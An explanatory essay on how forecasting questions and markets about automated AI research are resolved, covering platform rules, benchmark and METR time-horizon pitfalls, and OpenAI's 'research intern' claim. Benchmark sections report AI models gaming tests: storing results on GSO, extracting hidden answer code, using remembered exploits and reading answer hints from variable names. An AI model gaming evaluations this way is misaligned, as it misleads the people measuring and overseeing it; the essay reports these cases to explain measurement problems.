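# How forecasting questions and bets about automated AI research are resolved

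## How a forecasting question is settled, and why automated AI research is a hard case

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability and someone later settles by declaring what happened. On some websites, forecasters enter probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. On others, called prediction markets, they buy shares that pay out if the answer is YES, so a share that costs 34 cents and pays a dollar implies a forecast of roughly 34%. People also bet privately with one another.

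Many of these questions now concern AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do parts of the work of developing AI systems. If AI could do all of that work, each generation of systems might build the next, and progress could speed up sharply. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. The experts there broadly agreed that such a speed-up is possible but disagreed widely about how likely it is. Forecasting questions put numbers on that disagreement. The numbers depend on the rule for settling each question as well as on the state of AI, and a good rule for AI R&D automation is hard to write.

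### The parts of a question

Most people see a forecasting question's title, but its resolution criteria, the written conditions for declaring YES, NO or another outcome, can be much narrower. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a question titled *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* The title suggests an AI that does the whole job better than the best person alive, but the criteria require only a score above 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research-engineering tasks.

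The resolution source, which is the document, dataset or person to consult, is the website AI Digest. Under the fine print, any AI system counts if it runs within realistic limits and has no unfair advantage over the humans who took the same test. Extra tools and supporting software are allowed. The page holds four forecasts, each with a different time window, ending before 2026, 2027, 2028 or 2029. The remaining parts are the resolver, who applies the criteria and declares the outcome, and the list of outcomes the resolver may choose from. On most sites, that list includes more than YES and NO.

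When a question's title conflicts with its resolution criteria, the criteria determine the outcome. Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, warns traders that the title only describes the question and the rules define how it resolves. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares the criteria to a legal contract in its *FAQ* and says they override any conflicting background text on the page.

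The Manifold market can resolve YES without changing informed opinion much on the subject of its title. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) which developments would change their minds about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. Both groups thought that AI scores above the human level on RE-Bench would be weak evidence, since many of them already expected AI to max out the benchmark by 2027.

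On Metaculus, "before 2030" means before midnight UTC on January 1, 2030. A question about when something will happen resolves to the date when the criteria were met, even if the proof appears later. This matters for work inside companies, where the public may learn of a milestone long after it happens.

### Who declares the outcome

Metaculus has no trading, and only its administrators can resolve a question. Instead of choosing an outcome, they can resolve it as Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question's wording does not fit them. Forecasters get no score in either case. Metaculus added the option to annul in April 2023.

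One Metaculus question, on the average price of a ransomware kit in 2022, relied on a yearly Microsoft report. Microsoft dropped the figure, and the administrators found no substitute and resolved the question as Ambiguous. Another, on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", failed because researchers use the word in different senses. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). For questions it considers exceptionally important, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to pick the outcome that fits best.

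On Manifold, the person who creates a question also resolves it. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, creators may use their judgment and can resolve to a percentage between YES and NO. Moderators overturn their decisions only in exceptional circumstances. Only moderators and staff can cancel a market (resolve it "N/A"), which returns everyone's stakes and takes back any profit traders made by selling early. Under Manifold's guide for moderators, three moderators may take over an unclear market whose creator has stopped responding, and they cancel it unless all three agree on how to interpret it. If the creator has already resolved the market, the decision stands as long as it is at least weakly defensible.

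By default, anyone can propose an outcome for a Polymarket market by posting a bond, typically $750, and the market resolves that way if nobody objects within two hours. An objector must post a matching bond, and the first objection starts a new round of proposals. A second objection sends the question to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Polymarket says a disputed resolution takes four to six days. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, voters can choose Yes, No, or "Unknown / 50-50", which splits the payout, once the question's deadline has passed.

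Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, determines outcomes itself by applying each contract's rules to data from the source named in the contract, according to its *Market Outcomes*. Kalshi's rulebook of January 2025 has an unusual fallback for when nobody can determine the outcome. The exchange may pay holders the last traded price, so a contract last sold at 10 cents pays 10 cents. If there is no such price, or if Kalshi thinks it unfair, an internal Outcome Review Committee sets the payout, and nobody can appeal.

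In a private bet, the two parties write their own terms and either trust each other to concede or name a judge. If the outcome is unclear and they didn't agree in advance how to handle that, they have to negotiate, and the obvious solution is to return the stakes.

Questions with the same title could resolve differently on different platforms. Suppose that by the deadline a laboratory's staff are telling journalists that their model now does nearly all of their research, and nobody outside the laboratory can check. Metaculus might leave every forecast unscored. On Manifold, the question's creator could resolve it YES if they believed the staff. Polymarket's voters could split the payout between YES and NO, and Kalshi could settle at the last traded price.

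More careful drafting can prevent only some disputes. In early 2026, *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed a series of disputed markets and blamed most of the disputes on genuinely ambiguous rules. The column takes the view that no rule-writer can foresee every situation that might arise.

### Why "replace a researcher" resists a rule

Metaculus advises its question-writers against asking "When will the United States collapse?" and prefers a question about the country's score in a named annual report. A question about when there will be "an AI that can replace a machine learning researcher" is nearly as hard to settle as the one about collapse.

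One difficulty is that AI research involves several kinds of work. Toner and colleagues divide it roughly between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, and research engineers, who write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs. In 2025, AI helped mostly with the engineering.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a finer breakdown. O\*NET is the standard database of tasks in American jobs, but its entry for computer scientists is too vague to be of use here. The proposal splits AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, some as specific as catching problems in a training run while it is under way, and rates how far current AI automates each task.

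Their scale shows how gradual replacement is. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3 it does large chunks of the task under close human direction, at 4 it completes most of the task while a person supervises and approves, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A question-writer has to decide which ratings count as replacing a researcher, and people who know the work well will disagree. For example, a system rated 5 on forty of the tasks and 2 on the others might let a laboratory do the same work with fewer people, without being able to take over any one person's job.

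Even the list of tasks is open to argument. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are subjective and that some tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise the key takeaways, may not need automating if AI systems pass results to each other directly. AI systems may also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list drawn from human workflows would not cover that work.

The word "can" also leaves a choice between asking whether a model is able to do the job and asking whether the company has actually replaced the person. A model might be able to do the job but cost more than the person, or the company might keep the person on to check the model's work. The question about ability could then resolve yes while the question about staffing resolves no.

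AI companies hold most of the evidence. Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outsiders' knowledge of AI R&D automation depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. They also have a stake in the answer. OpenAI, for instance, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and a public target like this gives a company a reason to declare success early. A company whose safety policy requires burdensome safeguards at the same milestone has a reason to read the definition strictly. Better data might not resolve the disagreement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can reconcile the same new facts with opposite views.

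When evidence is missing, NO is especially hard to establish. Metaculus once ran a question on whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A clear press report could have established YES, but establishing NO would have taken an unreasonable amount of research, so the administrators voided the question. Their policy is to void such questions even when the event does occur. Otherwise, they reason, experienced forecasters would notice that these questions could only resolve YES or be voided, and would raise their forecasts.

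Questions about AI inside laboratories have the same problem. A company's silence is consistent both with the milestone being years away and with the company having already passed it. A resolver who treats silence as NO will therefore sometimes be wrong, but may have no other grounds for resolving NO.

### Forecasters predict the resolution

Metaculus calls what those experienced forecasters do "meta-predicting", and everyone who cares about a score or a payout has reason to do it. The score depends on what the resolver declares. A false YES is a resolution that the milestone was reached when it was not, and a false NO is the reverse. If YES and NO are the only outcomes, the chance of a YES resolution is

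P(YES) = P(event) × P(YES given event) + P(no event) × P(YES given no event)

A forecaster might think there is a 0.40 chance that an AI able to replace a researcher will exist by the deadline. If it does exist, she expects the question to resolve YES with probability 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for a false NO. If it does not, she allows 0.10 for a false YES, perhaps because a company makes an inflated claim and the resolver accepts it. Her forecast that the question will resolve YES should be 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.28 + 0.06 = 0.34, which is consistent with her 0.40 probability that the AI will exist.

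An onlooker who sees only the 0.34 cannot work backwards to the 0.40. There is one equation and three unknowns. Solved for the event, it becomes

P(event) = [P(YES) − P(YES given no event)] ÷ [P(YES given event) − P(YES given no event)]

and the same price fits very different beliefs about AI:

| P(YES given event) | P(YES given no event) | P(event) at a price of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
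| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

With the forecaster's own error rates, the price should stay between 0.10 and 0.70, however sure traders become about the event. A market stuck at 70% might reflect real doubt about AI, or near-certainty about AI combined with doubt about the resolver. A sudden fall might follow a disappointing model or a comment from the question's author about how strictly she means to read the criteria. Manifold overlooks this difference in its *FAQ*, which describes the price in one place as the probability of the underlying event and in another as the chance that the market will resolve YES.

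Unclear outcomes complicate the calculation further. If annulled questions are not scored, a forecast is effectively conditional on the question not being annulled. If a 50-50 ruling pays half, as on Polymarket, a YES share is worth the probability of YES plus half the probability of a 50-50 ruling. A price of 0.34 could therefore mean a 0.24 chance of YES and a 0.20 chance of a 50-50 ruling.

Error rates can be small on ordinary questions. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 questions, mostly on public affairs, and hired an expert forecaster to check 100 of the resolutions. The expert found one false YES, one false NO and two questions that the agents should have annulled. But the agents had already thrown out any question that did not look certain to be resolvable. The expert would have annulled three questions in all, each because a data source was not available.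 Data sources are normally unavailable for research inside AI companies, so error rates like the 0.30 and 0.10 in the example are plausible.

Both rates depend heavily on the evidence a question-writer chooses, and questions about automated AI research draw on five kinds. Some use test scores, as the RE-Bench market does. Others resolve when a company announces that it has built such a system. A third group uses the thresholds in companies' own safety policies. For example, a Manifold market on when an AI built by Google will reach the first "autonomy level" for machine learning research in the company's safety framework resolves "As reported by Google". A fourth group uses workforce data, such as hiring and headcount, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of a model. The fifth relies on named judges, as in *Long list of AI questions*, where one entry on the computing power needed to match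 earlier benchmark results resolves to a resolution council's best estimate.

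## Questions settled by test scores

Many questions about AI R&D automation are resolved using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The question writer specifies the benchmark, the score that counts, the tools the AI may use, and the number of attempts it gets, as well as which leaderboard or report to check and when. If these terms are clear, the resolver only has to look up a number.

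A question about a test score can be ambiguous if it leaves out a detail such as the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, published two scores for it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A question on whether any AI would reach 90% could resolve either way unless its author had named a harness.

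The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.3, five tries raise the success rate from 30% to 83%. Researchers call this scoring method pass@k. It overstates how well an AI would do in a real job if nobody there could tell it which of its answers was right.

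### Two questions from AI Digest's 2026 survey

AI Digest ran a survey of forecasts about AI in 2026, and Manifold hosts markets that match its questions. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* covers a private test that OpenAI made from research and engineering problems that had delayed its own staff. The market resolves to the best score reported by the deadline, or to ambiguous if nobody publishes a result in 2026. The AI may browse the web. Pass@k scores, which count a problem as solved if any of several attempts is correct, are excluded because engineers stuck on a problem generally have no automatic grader to check their guesses.

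The AI's computing power also may not cost more than paying people to do the same work. To set this budget, the resolver estimates what it would cost to have people solve each problem, then ranks the problems from cheapest to most expensive. If the AI solved 40% of the test, the resolver adds up the costs of the cheapest 40%, regardless of which problems the AI solved. For every problem the AI missed, the resolver adds the cost of the most expensive problem in that group.

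Suppose a test has ten problems that would cost $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000 to have people solve. An AI that solves four is credited with $10,000 for the cheapest four plus $4,000 for each of the six it misses, or $34,000. OpenAI's test is private, so an outsider would have to guess both the human costs and the computing bill. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes the final decision.

On May 9, 2026, traders gave the highest probability, 20%, to a score between 30% and 40%, and a 5% probability to a score of 80% or more. Two months later, OpenAI stopped using the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, explains that some of the problems were "not solvable under test conditions", which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same explanation in September and reports on replacement tests.

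The market's criteria cover a change in the task set but not OpenAI abandoning the test. Read literally, they still determine an outcome when the market closes at the end of December. If OpenAI published any result earlier in 2026, the market resolves to the best score on record, and otherwise it resolves ambiguous. But the unsolvable problems limit the possible score. If they made up a fifth of the test, for instance, no AI could have honestly scored above 80%, which would have ruled out the top two ranges that people could bet on.

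Manifold's *What will be the best GSOBench score by Dec 31, 2026?* relies on a public leaderboard. GSO tests whether an AI can make software run faster. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) took the 102 tasks in *GSO* from 10 codebases where expert programmers had already found a speedup. According to Epoch AI, the AI gets the code from before the speedup. To solve a task, it must achieve at least 95% of the experts' speedup in a single attempt, and its code must still pass the correctness tests.

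The market uses GSO's "hack-adjusted" score because models often cheat on the test. Shetty and Jain (2025) ran an automatic detector on recent models' solutions and found that on average 30% involved cheating, for example by storing results instead of computing them faster. In 18% of attempts, the model cheated and still passed the correctness tests. According to GSO's leaderboard page, the detector compares the model's code with the experts' solution and the test cases. The score therefore depends partly on what the detector classifies as cheating.

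GSO's makers reported in their winter 2025 update that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. By March 8, 2026, traders put the chance of a final score below 30% at 2% and the chance of 60% or more at 63%. If GSO's makers release a new task set of comparable scope before the deadline, the market will use that set, so traders may be forecasting scores on unreleased tasks.

### METR's time horizon

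METR's time horizon expresses test results in hours. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, though for some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It runs each AI six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task and h is the time horizon, the curve is

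P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b is 1, an AI with an 8-hour horizon should succeed at 2-hour tasks 80% of the time.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the tasks many times and refitting the curve, and the intervals have become very wide. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher who explained the figures had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

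A question might ask whether any AI has reached a time horizon of 8 hours, roughly a working day. If the best model available is Opus 4.6, with a point estimate of 12 hours, the question resolves YES under criteria that use the point estimate. It resolves NO if the criteria require the whole interval to lie above 8 hours, because the lower bound is 5.3 hours. The stricter rule makes a false YES less likely but a false NO more likely. It could also be met without any improvement in AI, if METR added more long tasks and so narrowed the interval.

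Cotra, who works at METR, had the same problem with her own forecast. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon covered her entire range, so the measurement could not show whether AI had already reached the level she predicted.

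Corrections can also reverse an outcome. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, a figure recorded on February 20 in *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026). METR corrected a calculation mistake on March 3, and Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours on March 5. A question with a threshold of 14 hours would have resolved YES in February and NO in March.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure. In June 2026 METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR published three estimates, which give different answers to a question on whether the model's time horizon is at least 24 hours:

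| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Outcome by point estimate | Outcome by lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | NO | NO |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | YES | NO |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given | YES | unknown |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It adds an estimate to its public list only when it can vouch for the number, and as of September 2, 2026, the list's update log had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. A resolver would have found three figures in METR's evaluation but none on the list.

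The list also leaves out models that METR hasn't had time to test. On the same date it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models, but resolving a question from it means treating it as one.

Much of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique, describes a similar weakness in the original results of March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% time horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the estimate.

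The choice of curve also affects the 50% time horizon. METR explained in a March 2026 note that its curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to raise the horizon. Reasonable alternative curves would lower it for recent models.

A question about how fast time horizons double is safer than one about whether a particular model has passed a particular level, because errors in estimating how long tasks take people affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

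METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which tasks it uses. When METR moved to a larger task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new set was better and accepted that it slightly changed what was being measured. A forecasting question that is open during such a change should specify which version of the task set will be used to resolve it.

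Equal multiples of a time horizon do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

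METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities of public models are improving but getting harder to measure. One open-ended task was to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to test is part of a research scientist's job, but a question that resolves on a time horizon measured with automatically checked tasks would not cover it.

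### Capabilities defined by a demonstration

Some questions describe a task an AI must be able to do instead of using a benchmark. One Metaculus question resolves on the date when an AI exists that could build a general-purpose programming system capable of writing, from scratch, a deep-learning system that transcribes human speech.

Commenters disputed whether AI had already met this condition. The argument that it had is that speech recognition has become routine. A coding model can write a standard training script of under a hundred lines and run it on public recordings. The extra step, in which the AI trains a second coding model on public data and that model writes the script, is also routine, though expensive. The argument against is that "from scratch" might mean the AI must invent a new design. The question's background text supports this stricter reading, because it describes the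 milestone as a step towards AI that can improve itself.

On Metaculus, a question's resolution criteria override its background section, but here the criteria don't define the disputed words. The literal reading supports the commenters who thought AI had already met the milestone, though it makes the milestone fairly trivial, since the resulting speech system need not be good by current standards. The criteria also require only that an AI *could* do the job. Training a coding model costs so much that nobody is likely to do it just to settle a question, so the administrators would have to judge what would happen if someone tried.

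Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* is about a coding milestone from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which expected AI to overtake every living programmer in January 2027. The market resolves YES on February 1, 2027 if there is no economically valuable coding task that a person can do and an AI cannot. A single counterexample is enough for NO, and it can come from any legitimate benchmark that AI has not yet mastered, as long as a person can complete the task independently.

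The market resolves NO if there is even one task at which the AI doesn't beat every living programmer. To resolve it YES, the resolver must be satisfied that no such task exists. An AI that won at 9,999 out of 10,000 tasks would therefore still leave the market at NO, even though most people would say it had surpassed human programmers.

In April 2025 the market's creator tightened the criteria further, requiring that the AI be able to replace any developer in all their technical work, including designing and monitoring systems. One commenter agreed with the decision but said it differed from what the criteria had implied. The creator also exempted work specific to AI research, so a YES would not establish that AI can replace a machine learning researcher. The price was 40% on August 2, 2025, which seems high given that a single developer the AI couldn't replace would rule out a YES. Some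 buyers may have relied on the market's title instead of its criteria.

### How a test fails as a source

A benchmark is saturated when the best AI systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench in July 2026 partly because it was nearing saturation, and METR wrote in February that even its enlarged task set was nearly saturated. Saturation isn't a problem for a question with a low threshold, which resolves YES, but it is a serious problem for a question about which company's model will be best, because the ranking may depend on noise or a few faulty tasks.

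An AI may also have seen the answers. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench. In one task, it failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. In a biology test, a variable name included "single_true", and some interim versions of the model worked out from it how many correct answers to look for. AI Digest's criteria let the resolver adjust or disqualify contaminated scores. But OpenAI found these problems by reading transcripts, which a resolver outside the company would not normally have.

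Sometimes a prominent user stops using a benchmark while questions about it are still open. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for fixing bugs in real software, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A question tied to the benchmark could still resolve on any published score, but the score would be poor evidence of how well AI writes software.

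A company that keeps a test private can stop reporting scores, and nobody else can run the test. The outcome then depends on how the question resolves when no scores are published. AI Digest's question on OpenAI-Proof Q&A resolves ambiguous if a whole year passes without results. A question on whether any model will score above 50% would more likely resolve NO, even if a model inside OpenAI could easily score that high.

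Even an accurate score may be weak evidence of whether AI can do the job. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

METR cautions that a time horizon of 8 hours does not mean an AI can do a professional's day of work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it times have about as much background knowledge as a new hire. In follow-up work, METR found that AI does substantially worse when graders judge its work as a whole than when the work is scored automatically. These results suggest that AI will usually pass a test threshold before it can replace the professional, so a question that treats the two as equivalent will tend to resolve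 YES too early.

An outsider who sees better evidence inside a company may not be able to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

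## Questions settled by a company's announcement

When outsiders cannot see a company's evidence, a question writer can ask what the company will say about it. An announcement has a date and a public text, and reading it takes a few minutes. The resolver does not need to access the model, pay for tests or make technical judgments about machine learning. NO is also much easier to establish than for a question about what an AI can do, because the resolver only has to confirm that the company did not make the announcement by the deadline.

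A question settled by a company's announcement measures the company's decision to make one. A company can keep quiet about a system it has, or announce one that outsiders would consider less capable than the company says. If the milestone has happened, the chance of a YES is the chance that the company says so before the deadline; if it has not, it is the chance that the company claims it anyway. Both chances depend on executives, lawyers and competitors as well as on AI.

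### OpenAI's automated research intern

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave dates for two milestones. The Information reported that Pachocki predicted OpenAI would have AI able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026. The second milestone was an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman described both as internal goals, said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and warned that OpenAI might "totally fail".

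About six months before the first date, a podcast host asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had met its goal. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long the system can work autonomously and how specific its instructions have to be. An intern could try out a particular idea for improving a model, but it could not act on an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment". Pachocki did not name a test or a pass mark.

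On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI also reported how heavily its researchers use AI agents, and cautioned that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as those figures.

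The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. At a developer conference on September 29, Altman said, "We now have an AI research intern." Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reported that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, then said that the company's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. If the figure is close to a third, the models fail or need help on nearly two-thirds of these tasks.

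Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The article accepts that the numbers are probably accurate, but complains that nobody outside OpenAI can check them and that the definition is undemanding, because the tasks are well-defined, a person is steering, and the work lasts days rather than months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, was also careful to say that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics".

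OpenAI's definition is partly defensible. Human interns also do well-defined tasks under direction, and Pachocki had described the AI intern in much the same terms months earlier, so the company did not invent an easy definition at the last minute. But he had talked about how long a system can work *autonomously*, while the September definition uses the time a skilled person would need for the task. An AI could therefore meet it on a three-day task even if a researcher corrected it every hour.

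Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket do not appear to have run a question on OpenAI's goal. The closest is Manifold's *AI for AI 1*, on when an AI will be able to do "intern-level" machine learning engineering. Under the market's terms, its creator decides the outcome somewhat subjectively. The basic idea is a model that the creator could use instead of hiring an intern. For example, it should be able to turn a paper into a rough working program and tune the settings of an existing model. OpenAI's announcement might influence the creator but would not settle the market.

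If somebody had written a question on the goal in late 2025, small differences in wording would have changed the outcome:

| What the question asks | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Does OpenAI announce by September 30, 2026 that it has met its intern goal? | YES |
| Does OpenAI announce this before September 1, 2026? | NO |
| Does OpenAI have such a system before September 1, 2026? | Unclear |
| Does any OpenAI researcher publicly prefer a model to a human intern for most tasks? | YES by July 2026 |
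| Does OpenAI announce an "autonomous" research intern? | Open to dispute |

The second and third rows differ because OpenAI did not give the date it reached the goal. On September 29 Altman said this had happened "a few weeks ago", which could mean late August or early September. People could also read "by September" as either before the month begins or before it ends.

The YES in the fourth row comes from a conversation at a conference, where Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He said this about two months before the official statement. A question that depends on what "OpenAI says" has to specify whether an employee's remarks to a reporter count as a statement by OpenAI.

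### What FutureSearch's 43% refers to

FutureSearch, a company that runs an AI forecasting system, asks about a stricter version of the milestone that requires a system described as "autonomous". In October 2026, it put the probability at 43% and attributed this to deep ambiguity over whether OpenAI's September announcement qualifies.

Nearly all the relevant facts were already public, including OpenAI's statement and the definition. The case for NO is strong on the literal wording, because OpenAI wrote "under human direction" and added that its agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. The case for YES is that an intern can be autonomous within an assignment that someone else has chosen, and that OpenAI's models do finish some day-long tasks alone. Two people who agree on what OpenAI's agents can do could therefore still resolve the question differently.

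The 43% therefore doesn't mean there is a 57% chance that OpenAI's claim to have a research intern is false. It isn't a market price either, so nobody necessarily loses money if it is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model with a program that leads it through a long research process. Such a system can read the criteria closely, but it has no special knowledge of how a resolver will interpret "autonomous".

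FutureSearch's forecast may also include some chance of a later announcement. FutureSearch says it considered when laboratories will "achieve and admit to" running experiments with no human steering. Suppose it gave the September statement a 35% chance of qualifying and, if that failed, a 12% chance of a clearer statement before the deadline. Its forecast would then be 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.12, or about 43%. A forecaster who gave the September statement a 43% chance and expected no later announcement would give the same forecast.

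Confusion between "automated" and "autonomous" predates the announcement. OpenAI's stated goal was an *automated* research intern, but the background text of a Manifold question from spring 2026 gives the target, in quotation marks, as an "autonomous research intern". Unlike "automated", "autonomous" suggests that the work has little or no supervision. A question writer who paraphrases a company's goal can easily ask about a different goal by mistake.

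### A training run managed by AI

Hauke Hillebrandt created the Manifold market *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run*. A training run adjusts a model's parameters on data, often using thousands of chips at once, and handing an expensive one to an AI would show considerable trust in it. The market covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a qualifying statement must appear between April 1, 2026 and the end of 2027.

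The criteria are meant to ensure that a company's vague boast isn't enough for a YES. The AI agent *initiated* the run only if it chose at least one important setting itself, such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) or a variant of the model's design. Launching a job that a person had fully configured does not count. The agent *managed* the run only if it could change the settings or move computing resources without anyone reviewing the change first.

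The approval condition allows a person to give a general go-ahead at the start of the run. The company has to state that, for the rest of the run, the agent worked autonomously, or without human approval of individual steps, or under a published list of permissions that let it finish. If the agent pauses the run or something fails, and a person has to approve the restart, the run does not count. Hardware failures are common in large runs, so this condition could matter a great deal.

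The criteria require a single run that uses more than $10 million of computing, valued at the market price of renting the chips. Salaries, buildings and data do not count, and the company cannot add up many small experiments to reach that amount. The statement must come from the company's newsroom or technical blog, a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report, or a published permission list or autonomy framework, so a remark like Brown's would not qualify.

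The threshold is $1 million in the question's title and in the one-sentence "full question" at the top of the description, but $10 million in the longer question and the detailed criteria below it. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run on 10,000 chips would pass the lower threshold after 50 hours and the higher one after about three weeks. A company that let an agent manage a week-long run on those chips would have spent about $3.4 million, which meets the threshold in the title but not the one in the criteria.

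The usual rule that criteria override titles favours the $10 million figure, but it is less decisive here because the $1 million figure also appears in the description, in a sentence presented as the full question. Hillebrandt could probably resolve a $3.4 million run either way without Manifold's moderators overruling him. He could remove the conflict by changing one figure to match the other, though traders who had relied on the figure he changed would have a reasonable complaint.

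The inconsistency may come from how the question was made. According to a note at the bottom, the text came from an automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions. The source was *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which proposes tracking the actions that companies let AI take without permission. The heading for resolution sources has nothing under it. In May 2026 the market stood at 31%, but only two people had traded, so the price doesn't show a consensus.

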